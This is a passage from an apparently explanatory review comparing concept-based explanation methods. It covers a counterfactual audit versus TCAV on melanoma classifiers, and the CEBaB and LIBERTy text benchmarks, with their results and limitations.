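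| 6 | The pigmentation effect is positive in at least 12 of 15 ISIC 2020 classifiers and is the largest of the four on average | Before the third run | Positive in 15 of 15, rule met |
| 7 | The same in at least 5 of 6 classifiers trained on another dataset, HAM10000 | Before the third run | Positive in 6 of 6, rule met |

Rule 8 only described how well the concept models agreed with expert labels from another hospital.

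### How the four methods compared

Besides the audit, the team tested their own version of TCAV, the Captum library's version, and an observational method that uses linear regression to predict a classifier's logit for a real image from B's concept readings and the image's colour. To pass, the team's TCAV had to rank the target first, with a score significantly different from those of random CAVs, in six of eight combinations of layer, concept examples and target images. Captum's version had to do so in three of four.

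The last two columns give the average rank correlation between two classifiers' concept scores, where 1 means the same ranking.

| Method | Matched controls, labels from A | Matched controls, labels from B | Same architecture, different seed | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TCAV, team's version | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.07 |
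| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Observational | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The observational method had no pass rule set in advance, so its results are the number of times the target had the largest coefficient. Its result of 12 out of 12 is circular because B's readings both defined the labels and served as the predictors.

The team's TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls but in none of the four vision transformers. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weak performance to the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, where the head is linear and every score is therefore 0 or 1. Such scores could explain the poor agreement between seeds, but not the failures on the transformers. For the transformers, the team fitted the CAVs to activations averaged over all image patches, although the output depends directly on only one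 of the final activation vectors. This mismatch may have contributed to the failures.

The audit passed all 16 controls, but the four controls for each concept share their training pairs, so this is closer to four independent successes. The matched controls also covered only concepts that the generator could change reasonably well. TCAV doesn't need a generator, so the audit might have done less well against TCAV in a test on all seven concepts.

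The negative controls showed another weakness. On the logit scale, the audit's largest effect for the first control was 0.023 times the melanoma classifiers' median, below the limit of 0.25, while the ratio for the team's TCAV was 0.83. But this control's logits hardly varied. Dividing each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits raised the audit's ratio to 0.47, above the limit. Among the 18 shuffled-label classifiers, 13% of the audit's tests found a significant positive effect, and four classifiers would have passed as pigmentation controls.

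A better measure is the target's effect minus the largest other effect, divided by the standard deviation of the logits. For pigment network and vascular structures, this margin was higher in every matched control than in any shuffled-label classifier. The same was true for seven of the eight matched controls for pigmentation. For regression structures, the margin was close to zero. The team chose both this measure and the rescaling of rule 1 after seeing the results, and added the check of which concepts the generator could change after the audit runs.

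### From controls to melanoma classifiers

The audit and the observational method both recovered every matched control but gave different results for the six original ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers. In the audit, pigmentation raised the melanoma logit by 2.77 on average, regression structures by 2.17, and vascular structures by only 0.29. The observational method ranked vascular structures first for all six classifiers and gave regression structures a negative coefficient.

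The controls couldn't predict this disagreement because matching removes most of the correlation between the target and the other concepts, so even a method that only detects correlations can find the right target. Melanoma classifiers, however, learn from images in which the concepts occur together, so a correlation with one concept may be due to another.

The generator's side effects may also have hidden part of the vascular effect. In an analysis designed after the audit, Rahman and colleagues estimated how much each measured change in the images contributed to the logit. The vascular changes added 0.40 to 1.25, but changes in other concepts subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. This explanation is tentative because the measured changes explained only 10–29% of the variation in the logit, and the analysis recovered only two of the four controls for regression structures.

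Results from one melanoma classifier may not apply to another. In the HAM10000 classifiers, pigmentation raised the logit by 4.01, but regression structures had a clearly positive effect in only one of six, and vascular structures lowered the logit by 1.08 on average. All these tests used the same generator, so they don't show whether another generator would give the same results.

### Counterfactual texts

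People can write the altered versions of a text. For *CEBaB*, they edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, producing 15,089 texts in total. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised one language model's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. Most explanation methods, including versions of TCAV and ConceptSHAP adapted to single inputs, predicted such effects less well than a simple baseline that found another review with the desired opinions and compared the model's outputs for the two reviews. TCAV was at a disadvantage because the direction of an edit was not one of its inputs, so it gave the same score whether the opinion of the food became better or worse.

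Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, published in January, generate the pairs from a causal model. Each concept's value depends on the concepts that influence it and on random noise. In a dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, the level of job tenure is

tenure = 0.8 × age group + noise

rounded to 0, 1 or 2. With noise of 0.1, a nurse in age group 0 has tenure 0. Moving her to age group 2 gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the counterfactual nurse is both older and more experienced. GPT-4o writes the original text from the concept values, a persona and a template. To produce the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, persona and template, changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it and has GPT-4o write a new text. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so random word choices don't add further differences.

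The three datasets concern violence against nurses, diagnosis from symptoms and CV screening. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts on average, but only 85% in the CVs, so some CV pairs may not show the intended change.

Toker and colleagues explain five language models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the tasks and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The eight explanation methods belong to four families:

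- Another language model, Gemini, edits the text to change the concept.
- Five matching methods find similar texts that have the desired concept value.
- LEACE removes the concept from the activations.
- ConceptSHAP divides importance among concept vectors computed with TCAV.

For local explanations, the benchmark compares the predicted effect of changing a concept on each class probability with the actual effect. The error distance averages three measures of how much the predicted and actual changes differ in direction and size, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect. If better education raises a probability by 0.3 and volunteering by 0.1, scores of 8 and 2 give the correct order even though their scale is arbitrary.

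The best local method was matching with a DeBERTa encoder trained on the task, with an average error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Gemini's edits had an average error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. Such edits had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues say this is probably because language models and people edit short reviews in similar ways. A method's performance can therefore depend on the kind of counterfactual used to test it.

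For global explanations, the benchmark averages the effects over all texts, takes absolute values and ranks the concepts. The score is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the same order, so random rankings average 0.5. ConceptSHAP needs access to a model's activations, and Toker and colleagues tested it only on the three models they had trained. These are the averages for those models:

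| Dataset | Matching with trained encoder | Gemini's edits | ConceptSHAP with TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosis | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| CVs | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues scored it only globally because it measures each concept's contribution to performance across a whole dataset. The poor result is unsurprising, since those contributions already differed from the concepts' effects in the film-review classifier. LIBERTy uses TCAV only to supply the concept vectors, so the result is little evidence about TCAV's sensitivities for single inputs.

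LIBERTy's measured effect of changing a concept also includes the effects of any resulting changes in concepts that depend on it. Changing gender in the CVs shifted GPT-4o's class probabilities by a total of 0.21 on average, compared with 0.68 for education. In LIBERTy's causal model, gender influences education and work experience, so the 0.21 doesn't prove that GPT-4o responds to gender itself.

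The best method's local error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3 but 0.48 for GPT-4o, probably because its own encoder is a DeBERTa trained on the same task and so closely resembles the first model. Its average error is therefore a poor guide to how well it would explain a new model. An analyst can check its accuracy by making a few counterfactual pairs for the new model and concept, which also measure the concept's effect directly.
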